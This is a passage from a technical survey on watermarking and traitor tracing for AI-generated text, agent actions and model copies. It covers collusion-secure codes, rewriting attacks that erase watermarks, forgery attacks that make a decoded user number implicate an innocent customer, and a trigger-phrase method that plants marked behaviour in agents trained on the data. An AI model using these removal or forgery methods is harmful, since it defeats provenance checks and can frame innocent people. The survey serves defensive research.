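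Liu and colleagues also tried rejecting results in which the decoder had unusually low or uneven confidence. The screen accepted about 95% of genuine single copies. With eight averaged copies, it rejected every mixture from AudioSeal, WavMark and TimbreWM, 88% from WMCodec and 78% from VoiceMark. Successful framing fell to 4.4% or less. The screen protects innocent customers, but the company still doesn't know who leaked the recording. The tests didn't include colluders who knew about the screen and tried to get around it.

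### Rewriting everything

Robust codes need some of the marks to survive, but a thorough rewrite may leave none. In 2023, Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* that, under two assumptions, no watermark can prevent this.

A watermark is *strong* if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably reducing the quality of the content. Strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold. The first is that the attacker can judge whether an altered version is still a good response to the original request. The second is that the attacker can make changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from one good response to practically any other. The attacker doesn't need the secret key, or even to know which watermark the company uses.

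The final rewritten version depends on the request and on what counts as a good response, but hardly at all on the marked text the attacker started with. So a detector that still found a mark in it would also find one in good text that was never marked. Zhang and colleagues removed three published text watermarks by rewriting, with only a minor loss of quality.

For a tracing code, such a rewrite amounts to δ = 1, where the formula for robust codes gives an infinite length. The size of the coalition also doesn't matter, because an attacker needs only one marked copy.

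How much this matters depends on the attacker. Cohen and colleagues reply that watermarks can still be useful, because even a little extra work can make a bad actor's job much harder. An attacker has to rewrite and check every document, while the company marks its reports automatically. Someone who pastes a report into a forum out of carelessness or spite may not do that.

The assumptions can also fail. A person who leaks a market report may be unable to tell whether a rewritten forecast still makes sense, and someone who could check every claim might not have needed the report. Zhang and colleagues expect this to become less of a problem for attackers as AI models improve. They argue that judging a text takes less ability than writing it, so an attacker could use a weaker model than the one that produced the marked text. The second assumption is least plausible for exact commands and short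 pieces of code, which have few good alternatives, but that also makes them hard to mark.

The proof doesn't rule out watermarks that withstand a limited set of changes, such as cutting passages or replacing some of the words. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers only limited changes of this kind. It applies while the leaked text stays close to enough of the model's original output, and doesn't cover heavier rewriting.

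## Marks carried in generated text

Cohen and colleagues' multi-user watermark, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2025, hides a codeword in everything a language model writes for a customer. To their knowledge, it was the first watermark secure against any sort of collusion.

Cohen and colleagues warn that not every watermark that can carry a message is suitable for carrying codewords from a collusion-secure code. An ordinary multi-bit watermark is guaranteed to return the message only when the text carries a single one. If two customers splice their reports together, the text carries two messages, and the decoder might return a word that the two customers' symbols could not produce. The tracing proofs would then no longer apply.

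### Two keys for every position

They start instead from a zero-bit watermark, such as the one that Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir published in 2023. Like SynthID-Text, their watermark guides the model's choice of tokens with random-looking numbers computed from a secret key and earlier text.

SynthID-Text uses only the last few tokens to choose which words to favour. When the same tokens recur in other texts, the watermark favours the same words again, which an observer might notice over many outputs. Christ, Gunn and Zamir use a longer stretch of text, so unpredictable that it practically never recurs, which keeps their watermark undetectable.

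To carry a codeword with L positions, the multi-user scheme works as follows:

1. The company creates two secret watermark keys for every position, one for the symbol 0 and one for the symbol 1.
2. When a customer sends a request, the system picks a position at random and looks up that customer's symbol there.
3. It writes the next *block* of text under the matching key. A block is a stretch with enough random choices in it for the zero-bit detector to work.
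4. It picks a new random position for the next block, and so on until the answer ends.
5. To trace a leak, the company runs the zero-bit detector on the text with all 2L keys. If it finds neither key of a pair, it records a gap at that position.
6. It passes the resulting word to the tracing rule of a robust code, which tolerates gaps.

Suppose customers A and B, who hold 011010 and 001110, publish a text made of six blocks. A's blocks carry positions 2, 3 and 5, and B's carry positions 2, 4 and 6.

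| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's codeword | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B's codeword | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Keys found in the leak | none | 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Word for the tracer | gap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At position 2 the detector finds both keys, and the scheme records a 0. The tracer could learn more by keeping both symbols and tracing every combination, because each combination is a word that the coalition could have produced. But the number of combinations doubles with every such position, so this soon becomes impractical.

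The marking assumption follows here from the soundness of the zero-bit watermark, whereas for films and software it rests on judgement. Both A and B have a 1 at position 3, so neither ever received text marked with the key for a 0 there. A sound detector almost never finds a key's mark in text that somebody produced without that key, however much they edited it.

Because the mark is undetectable, A and B can't tell which position a block belongs to, so they can't choose which positions to delete. They can drop as many blocks as they like, but the positions that go missing are random.

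### What the theorem promises

The theorem applies to any number of customers, any coalition limit c and any share of gaps δ below 1. If the coalition's text contains at least k* of the blocks its members received, the tracer identifies at least one member and nobody outside the coalition, except with negligible probability. The blocks can come from any of the members' answers, in any order, with unmarked text in between. The number k* doesn't grow with the amount of text the coalition has seen.

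The zero-bit watermark must be undetectable and sound, and its detector must recognise the mark from a single surviving block. The code must tolerate gaps in a share δ of its positions. The system must also be able to stop the model after any block and have it continue as if it had not been stopped, which ordinary language models allow.

Covering the positions is like collecting stickers when each packet contains one at random. With 20 positions, it takes about 72 blocks on average to cover them all, but a guarantee has to allow for bad luck. After k blocks, a given position is still empty with a probability of about e^(−k/L), so the chance that any of the L positions is empty is at most L times that. Setting this limit to e^(−λ), where λ is the security setting, gives

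k* = L (ln L + λ).

This example applies Cohen and colleagues' formulas, since they do not work through one themselves. Giving each of a million users a distinct number takes 20 bits. Setting λ = 40 limits the chance of an empty position to about four in a billion billion and requires 860 blocks. Allowing a one-in-a-million chance reduces this to 336 blocks.

A collusion-secure code needs far more. This table gives the block counts for a million users and three colluders, with λ = 40 and no gaps allowed:

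| Code | Positions | Blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tardos code, with the length formula in the watermarking paper | 497,000 | 26 million |
| Tardos code, with Tardos's own length formula | 48,000 | 2.5 million |
| Symmetric score, with the proved constant of 23.79 | 11,500 | 570,000 |

The first two rows differ because the watermarking paper gives the length as 100c² ln(n)·λ, which multiplies ln(n) by λ, while Tardos's formula, 100c² ln(n/ε), adds them when ε is e^(−λ). Multiplying them is a simplification that doesn't affect the theorem, but in this example it makes the code about ten times longer than necessary.

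Most of the blocks in the table go towards filling the last few positions. If the code can tolerate gaps, a second formula applies:

k* = L ln( 1 / (δ − √((λ + ln 2)/(2L))) ).

For a long code the square root is very small, so leaving half of the positions empty takes only about 0.7 blocks per position, compared with around 50 for the Tardos codes in the table. A longer robust code can therefore require less text, which surprised Cohen and colleagues. With half of the positions allowed to stay empty, the number of blocks is on the order of c² (ln c)² ln(n) λ, compared with c² ln(n) λ² for their Tardos code. Doubling λ therefore doubles the text for the robust code but quadruples it for the Tardos code.

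This helps at realistic settings only if the robust code's constant is small enough, and they say only that it is very large. For three colluders, a million users and λ = 40, the constant must be below about 3,100 for the robust code to need fewer than 26 million blocks, and below about 290 for it to need fewer than the 2.5 million in the second row. They also point to a code by Koji Nuida and colleagues that appears much shorter, but they could not work out its details to their satisfaction.

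Christ and Gunn designed a different watermark in 2024 that puts an entire message into one passage. The total amount of unpredictable text it needs is smaller, growing with L + λ instead of L times λ. But the passage has to come from a single answer and stay in one piece, so the watermark is poorly suited to tracing a coalition that splices many answers together.

The multi-user scheme keeps the zero-bit watermark's ability to detect generated text. However many users collude, one surviving block is enough to show that the model wrote part of a text, even if tracing the text to a user would take millions of blocks. The scheme also never traces a text to a user unless the detector finds a mark in it. But with a code of 48,000 positions, checking a text means running the detector about 97,000 times.

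### How long a block is

A model can't mark text unless it has some freedom in what it writes. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the Gettysburg Address. A detector that avoids false positives must treat Lincoln's words as unmarked, so it must also treat a correct answer, which is the same text, as unmarked.

*Fundamental Limits of Statistical Watermarking for LLMs* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a limit on every zero-bit watermark. Suppose an agent would write a particular command with a probability of 90%, and the company allows false alarms on 1% of unmarked texts. A person could type the same command, so the detector may flag it under at most 1% of possible keys. If the watermark leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, the detector must therefore miss at least 89% of the agent's outputs. The company can lower that figure by letting the watermark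 distort the probabilities, but shifting ten percentage points still leaves at least 79% of outputs undetected.

Unpredictability is measurable. If a model had a one in 1,024 chance of writing a certain passage, that passage contains 10 bits of *empirical entropy*, as much as ten coin tosses. For Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark, a passage of ℓ binary symbols counts as a block if its empirical entropy is at least

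(8/ln 2) · λ · √ℓ.

With λ = 40, this comes to about 462√ℓ. Even if every binary symbol were a fair coin toss, a block would need about 213,000 of them. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens uses 17 binary symbols per token, so a block would be more than 12,000 tokens long. Real text is much more predictable. At three bits of entropy per token, a block would take about 400,000 tokens.

The detector may well recognise shorter passages, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. At these settings, even the 860 blocks for a plain user number would total more than ten million tokens. Since each block must fit within one answer, an agent that writes short messages and commands might never complete a block.

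The guarantee for this watermark also requires blocks to survive word for word. It doesn't cover text in which someone has changed one word in every block, although the mark might still be readable. Christ and Gunn's zero-bit watermark tolerates some substituted words, and one by Noah Golowich and Ankur Moitra (2024) also tolerates insertions and deletions. Either could replace the original in the multi-user scheme if it also withstands users who adapt their prompts. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that both do, but have not proved it.

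### Prompts that depend on earlier answers

Earlier proofs of robustness cover only one answer to one prompt fixed in advance. Real users engage in *adaptive prompting*, in which they read an answer, change the request and try again, then combine several attempts into one text.

Christ and Gunn suggested an example in which a rule switches off an otherwise good watermark whenever the prompt already contains marked text. The watermark still works for fixed prompts, meaning those chosen without seeing the model's output, but a user who pastes the first answer into a second prompt receives an unmarked answer. The example exposed an error in an earlier version of Cohen and colleagues' paper, which had claimed that protection against fixed prompts was enough for certain schemes.

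Adaptive prompting occurs in agents even without an attacker, because agents routinely read their own earlier output before taking the next step. A watermark for agents therefore needs a proof that covers adaptive prompting.

Cohen and colleagues supplied a proof for Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark. To interfere with its random numbers, a user would have to make the system compute them twice from the same text. Each of those texts contains at least λ bits of empirical entropy, so the chance of producing a particular one is at most 2^(−λ), or about one in a trillion for λ = 40. If no text repeats, each answer behaves as if it were the only one, and the older proof applies.

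### If customers can recognise the marks

If customers could tell which key marked each block, a customer could publish only the blocks that carry one particular position. With 20 positions and 860 blocks, that would be about 43 blocks. The tracer would then recover only one digit of the user number, and out of a million customers, about half would share that digit.

Cohen and colleagues could prove little for watermarks that are not undetectable. Their theorem applies only if the leaked text contains essentially every block the coalition ever received, so it does not cover someone who reads a hundred market reports and leaks one. The coalition may rearrange the blocks, add other text and make any small edits the zero-bit watermark tolerates.

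This is a worst case because it assumes that customers can sort the blocks perfectly. Many watermarks that fall short of undetectability still reveal little. With one by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, the response to a single request is indistinguishable from ordinary output, and a pattern shows only across repeated requests. Cohen and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that their scheme would be reasonably secure with watermarks like this. They also suggest, again without a proof, making many keys for each symbol so that customers rarely see the same key twice, although the detector would then have to try all of them.

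### Fitting a user number into a few hundred tokens

Practical multi-bit watermarks are far more compact. Many follow MPAC, a design by KiYoon Yoo and colleagues. For each token, a secret key and the preceding text select one position in the message and divide the vocabulary into groups, one for each possible symbol. The watermark then makes the model more likely to choose a token from the group that represents the customer's symbol at that position. The decoder counts each token as a vote and picks the symbol with the most votes at each position.

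Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, improved on this by assigning tokens to segments of the message and adding an error-correcting code. Their scheme, which other researchers call RSBH, recovered the whole of a 20-bit message from 97.6% of 200-token texts, compared with 49.2% for Yoo and colleagues' method. They also proved that, at this setting, the message survives an average of 17 edits per paragraph by someone editing one customer's text.

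*SAEMARK* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) marks text without access to the model's internals, so a company could use it with a model that it reaches only through an API. The model writes up to 50 versions of each short passage, and a second model reduces each version to a number that measures how narrowly the passage focuses on a few features. The system keeps the version whose number is closest to a target derived from the customer's key. To identify a customer, the detector compares the sequence of numbers from a text's passages with the targets for every key.

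With ten passages of up to 20 tokens each, this method identified the right user out of 1,024 more than 90% of the time, and out of 8,192 users 75% of the time. It is much weaker on code. In a test of whether it could detect that text was marked, with false alarms limited to 1%, it detected 99.8% of English texts but only 50.2% of Python programs.

*WorldCup Sampling for Multi-bit LLM Watermarking* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts SynthID-Text's tournament to carry messages. Each token has two opposite scores, one for the symbol 0 and one for the symbol 1, and the customer's symbol determines which score decides the matches. Using two sets of scores at once lets each token carry two bits.

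| System | Message | Text length | Reported accuracy | Protection against coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSBH | 20 bits | 200 tokens | 97.6% of messages | Argued, later broken |
| SAEMark | 10 bits | up to 200 tokens | over 90% of messages | Named as a goal |
| SAEMark | 13 bits | up to 200 tokens | 75% of messages | Named as a goal |
| WorldCup | 16 bits | up to 256 tokens | 99.0% of bits | Not among the attacks tested |
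| WorldCup | 48 bits | up to 256 tokens | 91.6% of bits | Not among the attacks tested |

The WorldCup figures are for the model LLaMA3-8B and give the percentage of correct bits, not correct messages. If errors were independent, an accuracy of 99.0% per bit would leave about 85% of 16-bit messages intact, while 91.6% would leave only about 1.5% of 48-bit messages intact. Predictable text lowers the accuracy further. On short translations by a version of Gemma2-9B, WorldCup recovered 71% of the bits, where guessing would recover half.

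Yu and colleagues aim for collusion resistance, meaning that combining several keys should not help anyone remove or forge a mark. The attacks they report are word deletions and substitutions by a single editor. Wang and colleagues tested editing, paraphrasing and pasting marked text into other documents. Neither group tested attacks by customers who pool their answers.

A company could try to add collusion resistance by hiding a longer code in more text. If RSBH's capacity grew in proportion to length, the 2,600 positions that provably suffice against two colluders among a million customers would take about 26,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words. Resisting three colluders would take about 59,000 tokens. That is too long for a market report but possible for an account's output over several months. The proof would still depend on the marking assumption, which nobody has derived from anything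 more basic for these schemes.

### Making a text point to somebody else

Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda showed in *Pin It on Anyone* (October 2026) that the marking assumption can fail completely. They rewrote marked texts, without knowing the secret key, so that the company's decoder returned a user number they chose. Earlier attacks could remove a watermark or make text look marked, but to their knowledge none had changed the message in a multi-bit watermark to one the attacker chose.

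Researchers tested RSBH, MPAC and three other published schemes on text from four open models. Against MPAC, they used eight accounts for 8-bit numbers and twelve for 16-bit numbers. Between 96% and 100% of the rewritten texts decoded to exactly the number the researchers had picked at random. Ordinary paraphrases matched that number no better than chance.

The number of accounts attackers need varies widely by scheme. A single account was enough to defeat CycleShift, while RSBH resisted the attack until the attackers had enough accounts to cover the symbols in its codewords. Longer messages made the attack less effective only because 200 tokens were too few to embed them reliably, and the attack became more effective again with longer texts.

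The attacks also lower the quality of the text. Two language models rated each rewrite's faithfulness to its source from 1 to 5. For MPAC, the attackers' rewrites averaged 2.3 to 3.2, compared with 3.1 to 3.6 for ordinary paraphrases. The rewrites kept the topic but changed some of the content. That might spoil a leaked report, but it would matter less to someone who only wants an offensive text to carry a rival's number.

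Batorski and colleagues also proved a limit on how often any attack of this kind can succeed, under certain symmetry assumptions. For schemes like MPAC, an attacker with one account can't tell the positions of the message apart. If the victim's 20-bit number differs from the attacker's in ten places, there are 184,756 ways to choose those places, so the attack's chance of success is at most one in 184,756. Additional accounts with different numbers help the attacker tell the positions apart, and with enough of them the limit disappears.

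However, a single account can reverse every bit of its own message. Batorski and colleagues did this to MPAC with the same success rate of 96% to 100%. The resulting text contains only symbols that the account never received. No code can trace a coalition that can break the marking assumption in half of all positions, so adding a collusion-secure code to MPAC would not make these attackers traceable.

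Such a code could still protect innocent customers, because Tardos's limit on false accusations holds whatever the coalition writes, as long as the innocent customers' codewords stay secret. Bare user numbers don't give this protection. A million customers take up about 95% of all 20-bit numbers, so almost any wrong number belongs to someone. Even without an attack, if RSBH returned a random wrong number in the 2.4% of cases where it failed, a company would accuse an innocent customer over about 23 of every thousand leaked texts.

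The attack is consistent with the theorem about undetectable watermarks. All five schemes change the model's probabilities in ways that someone without the key can measure. This includes StealthInk, which was designed not to distort the text's distribution. The attackers also had more information than the theorem allows, because they could read every next-token probability from both the marked and the unmarked model.

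That information is easiest to get when a service runs a model whose weights anyone can download. For closed models, Batorski and colleagues regard the attack as a threat from insiders. They simulated all the accounts and did not test a commercial service. The attackers knew their own account numbers, and all the accounts shared one secret key. A company can remove some of these advantages by keeping the numbers secret, varying the key between accounts or withholding token probabilities.

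Batorski and colleagues conclude that companies should not treat a decoded user number on its own as conclusive evidence. Attackers can estimate without the key whether a rewrite will decode as they want, and in the tests every rewrite they rated certain to succeed did so. They could therefore publish only convincing forgeries. A company that keeps its answers can check whether the accused account ever received anything like the leaked text. But Yu and colleagues present watermarking as a way to attribute text without keeping sensitive content, and storing the answers gives up that advantage.

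## Marks carried in an agent's actions

A watermark in an agent's wording is lost if the platform logs only the agent's actions, such as bookmarking a social media post and tagging it #TravelInspiration. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026) use this example in *AgentMark* to argue for also hiding a mark in the agent's choice of action. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Behavioral Watermarking for LLM Agents*, cite a survey of 29 commercial agent platforms, 83% of which show outsiders only the final actions and conceal the reasoning and individual tokens.

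At many steps, an agent has several reasonable options, such as reading either of two files first. A marker can influence which option the agent takes, much as a text watermark influences the choice between two suitable words.

### Hiding bits in a choice

AgentMark asks the model to list its possible next actions with a probability for each, and then makes the random draw itself. In a worked example, an agent is helping someone buy a ticket and gives these probabilities:

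| Search | Book | Pay | Check in | Modify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 25% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

The system hides part of a user number in this choice as follows:

1. It divides the list into groups of equally likely actions. Search is 15 points more likely than Book, so the first group contains Search alone and has a 15% chance. Book is 10 points more likely than Pay, so the second group contains Search and Book, with 10% for each. The remaining groups contain the top three, the top four and all five actions, with chances of 9%, 16% and 40%.
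2. A secret key and the context of the step (its number, what the agent has just observed and its recent history) produce a series of random-looking numbers. The first number picks a group, in this case the one with all five actions.
3. Within a group, the hidden bits can decide, because every action is equally likely. With five actions, three stand for 00, 01 and 10, and the other two for 110 and 111.
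4. The key also scrambles the bits and rotates the order of the actions. Here the bits 01 become 10, which points to Check in, and the agent checks in.

The procedure leaves every probability unchanged. Book, for example, gets half of the second group's 20%, a third of 9%, a quarter of 16% and a fifth of 40%, which add up to its original 25%.

To decode the log, the company needs the key, the action taken, the list of probabilities and the context. It repeats the draws, finds the same group and rotation, reads 10 from the agent's choice and unscrambles it to 01.

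A step can hide more bits when the agent is less certain about which action to take. The ticket example carries about 1.6 bits on average. If the model had given one action a probability of 96% and the other four 1% each, the average would fall to 0.12 bits.

The guarantee applies to the probabilities that the model writes down, which may not match how it would have acted if it hadn't been asked for them. Asking for them does not seem to have hurt performance. On one set of household tasks, agents that listed probabilities succeeded about 89% of the time, with or without a mark, compared with 83% for agents that simply acted.

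### What marking does to the agent's work

Huang, Tan and colleagues tested AgentMark with the model DeepSeek-Chat on ALFWorld and ToolBench. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, an agent might have to heat an object and put it away. In ToolBench, agents call online services. The researchers also tested a cruder watermark that uses a key to choose half of the possible actions and multiplies their odds by about seven.

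| Tasks | Success without a mark | Success with AgentMark | Success with favoured actions | AgentMark's bits per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household, standard test | 89.5% | 89.3% | 78.8% | 1.19 |
| Household, unfamiliar combinations | 96.8% | 97.5% | 94.5% | 1.34 |
| Online services | 59.9% | 59.7% | 58.5% | 0.49 |

Favouring actions did the most damage on long tasks, where one poor choice leads to another. When agents had to find and place two objects, their success rate fell from 78.5% to 60.6%. AgentMark also worked with Gemini 2.0 Flash, carrying between 0.78 and 2.28 bits per step. Gemini's success rate fell by 2.8 percentage points on the standard household test and rose slightly on the other two sets of tasks.

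*Agent Guide* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents the cruder method, using simulated social media users who choose between liking, bookmarking, sharing, commenting, browsing and downloading. In each round, the system uses a key and the round number to pick a group of behaviours, then makes those behaviours more likely. A detector counts how many of the agent's choices fall into the favoured groups. The mark is zero-bit, so it carries no user number.

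After 50 rounds, marked agents scored on average between 4.2 and 4.7 standard deviations above chance, depending on their simulated personality. Unmarked agents scored between 0.6 and 1.1. If each favoured group contained three of the six behaviours, a score of 4.5 means about 41 of 50 choices fell into them. The smallest boost the method allows, 50%, would put only about 30 there, so the marked agents probably behaved quite differently from unmarked ones. Huang, Yang and colleagues did not measure whether this made them worse at anything.

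An and colleagues, who were testing a rival method, could not reproduce the strong signal. They ran Agent Guide with three small models on three sets of tasks, and its score never reached the detection threshold of 2.

A developer can combine an action mark with a text watermark. Huang, Tan and colleagues used AgentMark together with SynthID-Text in 149 runs on ToolBench. They decoded every action mark and detected the text watermark in 96.6% of the outputs. They applied SynthID-Text only to the agents' final text, so the experiment did not test whether watermarking everything a model writes would break its tool calls. Such a watermark also affects the names and arguments in those calls, where one wrong token can make a call fail.

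### Missing and altered steps

Logs are often incomplete because a platform deletes entries or a recording breaks off. AgentMark therefore spreads the user number over all the steps. Each hidden bit records whether a random selection of the number's digits has an odd or even sum. A tracer who collects enough of these bits can solve for the whole number, whichever steps are missing.

Huang, Tan and colleagues tested this on ToolBench logs with an 8-bit number, enough for 256 users. Their method tolerated far more missing steps than repeating the number did, especially when they pooled the logs of several tasks. To test single logs, they selected 25 that were long enough to decode when complete. An average ToolBench task carries only 4.9 bits, too few for an 8-bit number.

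The tracer also needs spare clues to recognise a false result. In simulations with a 128-bit number and no spare clues, 61% of unmarked logs passed as marked. Each spare clue roughly halves that rate. Eight brought it below 1%, and 14 left no false matches in a thousand trials. Limiting false matches to one in a million would take about 20 spare clues, so the tracer would need about six tasks from a ToolBench agent to identify one of 256 users.

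Changes to the log's wording are harder to deal with, because the key's random numbers depend on what the agent observed. Huang, Tan and colleagues had a language model reword the observations in 134 household tasks without changing the facts. The decoder then read the same bits as before in only 17% of the marked steps. A random guess at two bits is right 25% of the time, so the rewording may have left almost nothing to read. Wrong bits also do more harm than missing ones, because a single false clue can contradict all the others. Huang, Tan and colleagues suggest pooling the steps that survive, but the tracer would first have to identify them.

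An and colleagues address a different weakness in Agent Guide, whose favoured groups depend on the round number. If one entry is missing from the log, the detector checks every later action against the wrong group. In their method, the favoured group depends on the agent's previous three actions, so a missing action affects only the evidence from nearby actions. Detection declined gradually as they deleted more steps.

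To avoid false alarms caused by an agent's repetitive habits, the detector also scores the same log with a thousand wrong keys and checks whether the true key stands out. But this test cannot establish a false-alarm rate below about one in a thousand, so a company with a separate key for each of its thousand customers would need many more wrong keys.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, consider a reseller who stores an agent's logs and can edit them freely. Deleting steps disrupts a mark that depends on their position, and rewriting steps disrupts one that depends on their content, so they use both kinds. On ToolBench and ALFWorld, the content-based mark remained detectable after they deleted 70% of the steps, and rewriting by a language model left the position-based mark unchanged. The marked agents succeeded as often as unmarked ones.

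Other schemes are meant to prove who owns an agent. *TrajMark* (2026) combines evidence from several runs of a coding agent to recover an identifier, and adds a second, fragile mark that shows which part of a log somebody has altered. *LoRo-Mark* (2026) leaves an agent's normal work unchanged and produces its mark only in response to an authenticated request. The mark helps an owner who suspects that someone has repackaged the agent, but the log of an ordinary task contains no mark to trace.

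### Marking training data and shared reports

Companies also sell or publish records of agents solving problems, which others use to train their own agents. Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, mark these records so that the owner can tell whether someone trained on them. Their method, ActHook, adds a harmless extra step, such as listing a folder after creating a file, to 5% of the records. It also adds a key phrase, such as "It is an interesting question," to the request in those records. An agent trained on the data learns to take the extra step when it sees the phrase. The owner can then ask a suspect agent the same questions with and without the phrase and compare how often the step appears.

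A model with seven billion parameters was trained on 1,000 to 2,000 records of each kind. This table shows how often asking one question eight times revealed the mark, with false alarms limited to 1%. An independent step, such as checking a software version, can go anywhere, while a contextual step has to follow a particular action.

| Training data | Independent extra step | Contextual extra step | Success without a mark | Success with a mark |
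|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 97% | 73% | 75.3% | 75.3% |
| Web search | 95% | 39% | 75.8% | 75.3–77.1% |
| Software repair | 41% | 62% | 13.0% | 12.3–12.7% |

Asking more questions strengthens the evidence. The mark also survived most attempts to remove it. Paraphrasing the records reduced detection of the contextual mark in software repair almost to chance, but left the independent marks intact. Paraphrasing also made some of the training data worse, and in one test lowered success in mathematics from 75% to 52%. Further training on clean records had little effect until their number exceeded about 60% of the original dataset's size.

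Several agents may also write a report together, and someone may then paste it into an email without the agents' names. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, give each agent its own key, which shifts the probabilities of the words that agent writes. The mark is in the text, but it records part of what happened in the system, namely which agent wrote which passage. A detector moves a 64-token window along the report, scores it against every agent's key and looks for places where the highest-scoring agent changes.

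With four to six agents, this method assigned 94% to 96% of the tokens to the right agent. Replacing names, email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders made almost no difference. Nian and colleagues say the text stays as good as before but give no measurements of task success.

They also tested whether the marks help identify the agent responsible for a failure. After they removed the agents' names, a step-by-step analysis of the log identified the right agent in 24% of cases with the marks and in none without them. When the original names were available, the analysis was right in 29% of cases with the marks and 35% without them.

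A report written by several marked agents resembles a text that colluders splice together, and the detector can identify all the contributors. But this is easier than tracing colluders, because the detector has only a few keys to check and the agents don't try to hide who wrote what. Colluders could switch between accounts every few words, so that no 64-token window comes mainly from one account.

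### Accounts that pool their actions

Suppose three customers of the same company take turns letting their agents run one fake social media account. The account's activity log then mixes three markers. None of these five papers considers a coalition like this:

| Work | Damage or attacks it tests | Do several accounts cooperate? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Guide | None | No |
| AgentMark | Missing steps, logs that break off, reworded observations, wrong keys | No |
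| An and colleagues | Randomly deleted actions | No |
| Meng and colleagues | Filtering, paraphrasing, summarising, further training, searches for the extra steps and the key phrase | No |
| Nian and colleagues | Removed names, scrambled boundaries between passages, redaction | No |

None of these schemes combines its marks with a collusion-secure code either. Huang, Tan and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the watermark for future work, even those with only one account, and so do An and colleagues.

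AgentMark could not simply replace the user number with a collusion-secure codeword, because its odd-or-even clues break the marking assumption. Suppose customer A holds 10 and customer B holds 11. A step by A's agent shows that the two digits add up to an odd number, and a step by B's agent shows that the second digit is 1. The only solution is 01, which starts with a 0 although both customers' numbers start with a 1. With enough spare clues, the tracer would notice the contradiction and accuse nobody, which protects innocent customers but also lets the coalition escape.

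A developer could instead hide the symbols of a codeword in the agent's choices. The next table shows how many steps this would take, found by dividing the code lengths for a million customers by AgentMark's measured bits per step. This assumes that every hidden bit carries a new position in the codeword and that the tracer recovers all of them.

| What the mark carries | Positions | Steps using online services (0.49 bits) | Steps in household tasks (1.19 bits) |
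|---|---|---|---|
| User number only | 20 | 41 | 17 |
| Code for two colluders, proved | 2,600 | 5,300 | 2,200 |
| Code for three colluders, proved | 5,900 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Code for ten colluders, asymptotic optimum | 2,800 | 5,700 | 2,400 |
| Code for ten colluders, proved | 66,000 | 135,000 | 55,000 |

At 4.9 bits per task, the code for two colluders would take about 530 ToolBench tasks, and the proved code for ten would take more than 13,000. An account that posts all day might produce a record that long over several months. But an agent can delete a company's storage in a few steps, which are too few to carry even a plain user number.

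Separate keys would be an alternative for a small number of customers. Suppose a company gives each of its thousand customers their own Agent Guide key and wants at most a one-in-a-million chance of matching anyone innocent. The true key would have to score about 6 standard deviations above chance, which takes about 90 rounds at the signal strength that Huang, Yang and colleagues report. If three customers split the rounds equally, each key accounts for a third of the actions, while the random variation stays the same. The tracer then needs nine times as many rounds, or about 800. With ten customers, it needs about 9,000.

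The square of the coalition's size thus appears here too, even without a collusion-secure code. This calculation covers only colluders who take turns, not those who choose their actions more cleverly, and it assumes that the tracer knows the number of every round.

How much colluders can learn by comparing actions depends on whether they can repeat a situation exactly. AgentMark derives its random numbers from the key and the context. If all customers share one key, two accounts that start the same task in the same state get the same random numbers. Their agents then make the same first choice, unless they have to hide different bits or the model produces different probabilities. In repeated runs, the probabilities were very similar at the first step but diverged in later steps. Colluders who can reset a test environment might therefore be able to compare first steps almost as reviewers compare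 prints of a film. Giving each customer a separate key would prevent this, but the tracer would have to try every key.

This danger is greater for training data. If a company sold copies of a dataset with different ActHook marks, the copies would be identical except for the extra steps and key phrases. Meng and colleagues found that a language model given one copy had trouble telling the extra steps from normal ones. But two buyers could find most of the extra steps with an ordinary file comparison.

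### Recognising a model by its habits

Models also differ in how they work even without an inserted mark. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses these differences to check whether a coding service runs the model it advertises. Customers can watch the harness, the software that connects a model to files and tools, on their own computers, but they can't see which model is answering.

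The LIDAR method gives the agent three kinds of coding task, each in two versions. The tasks show whether the agent checks its work after an edit, how it recovers from a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts the specification. LIDAR then compares the records from these six tasks with earlier records from known models.

It named the right model in 91% to 99% of cases across 24 models from eight families, depending on which of three harnesses the models used. Recognising that a model was missing from its records was harder. When the test included unknown models from the same families, its balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, was about 80%.

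Every account shows the same traits, so comparing accounts doesn't help anyone remove them. For the same reason, nobody can use these traits to tell which customer's agent acted.

A model's traits also depend on the harness it runs in. Wang, Xie and colleagues had to collect separate reference records for each harness, and they cite earlier work in which the same model behaved quite differently from one harness to another. They also cite evidence that a provider can train a weaker model to imitate another model's traits, so a match does not prove which model is running.

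## Marks carried in copies of a model

Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within days it appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Mistral blamed a later leak on an employee of one of its early customers. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) cites both cases and points out that proving ownership of a leaked model doesn't identify who leaked it. Each licensee's copy needs its own fingerprint so that the owner can trace the leak.

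If a pirate offers the model only as an online service, the owner can ask it secret questions and look for answers planted in one licensee's copy. An owner who obtains the weights, for example through a court order, can also look for a pattern in them.

### Planted questions and answers

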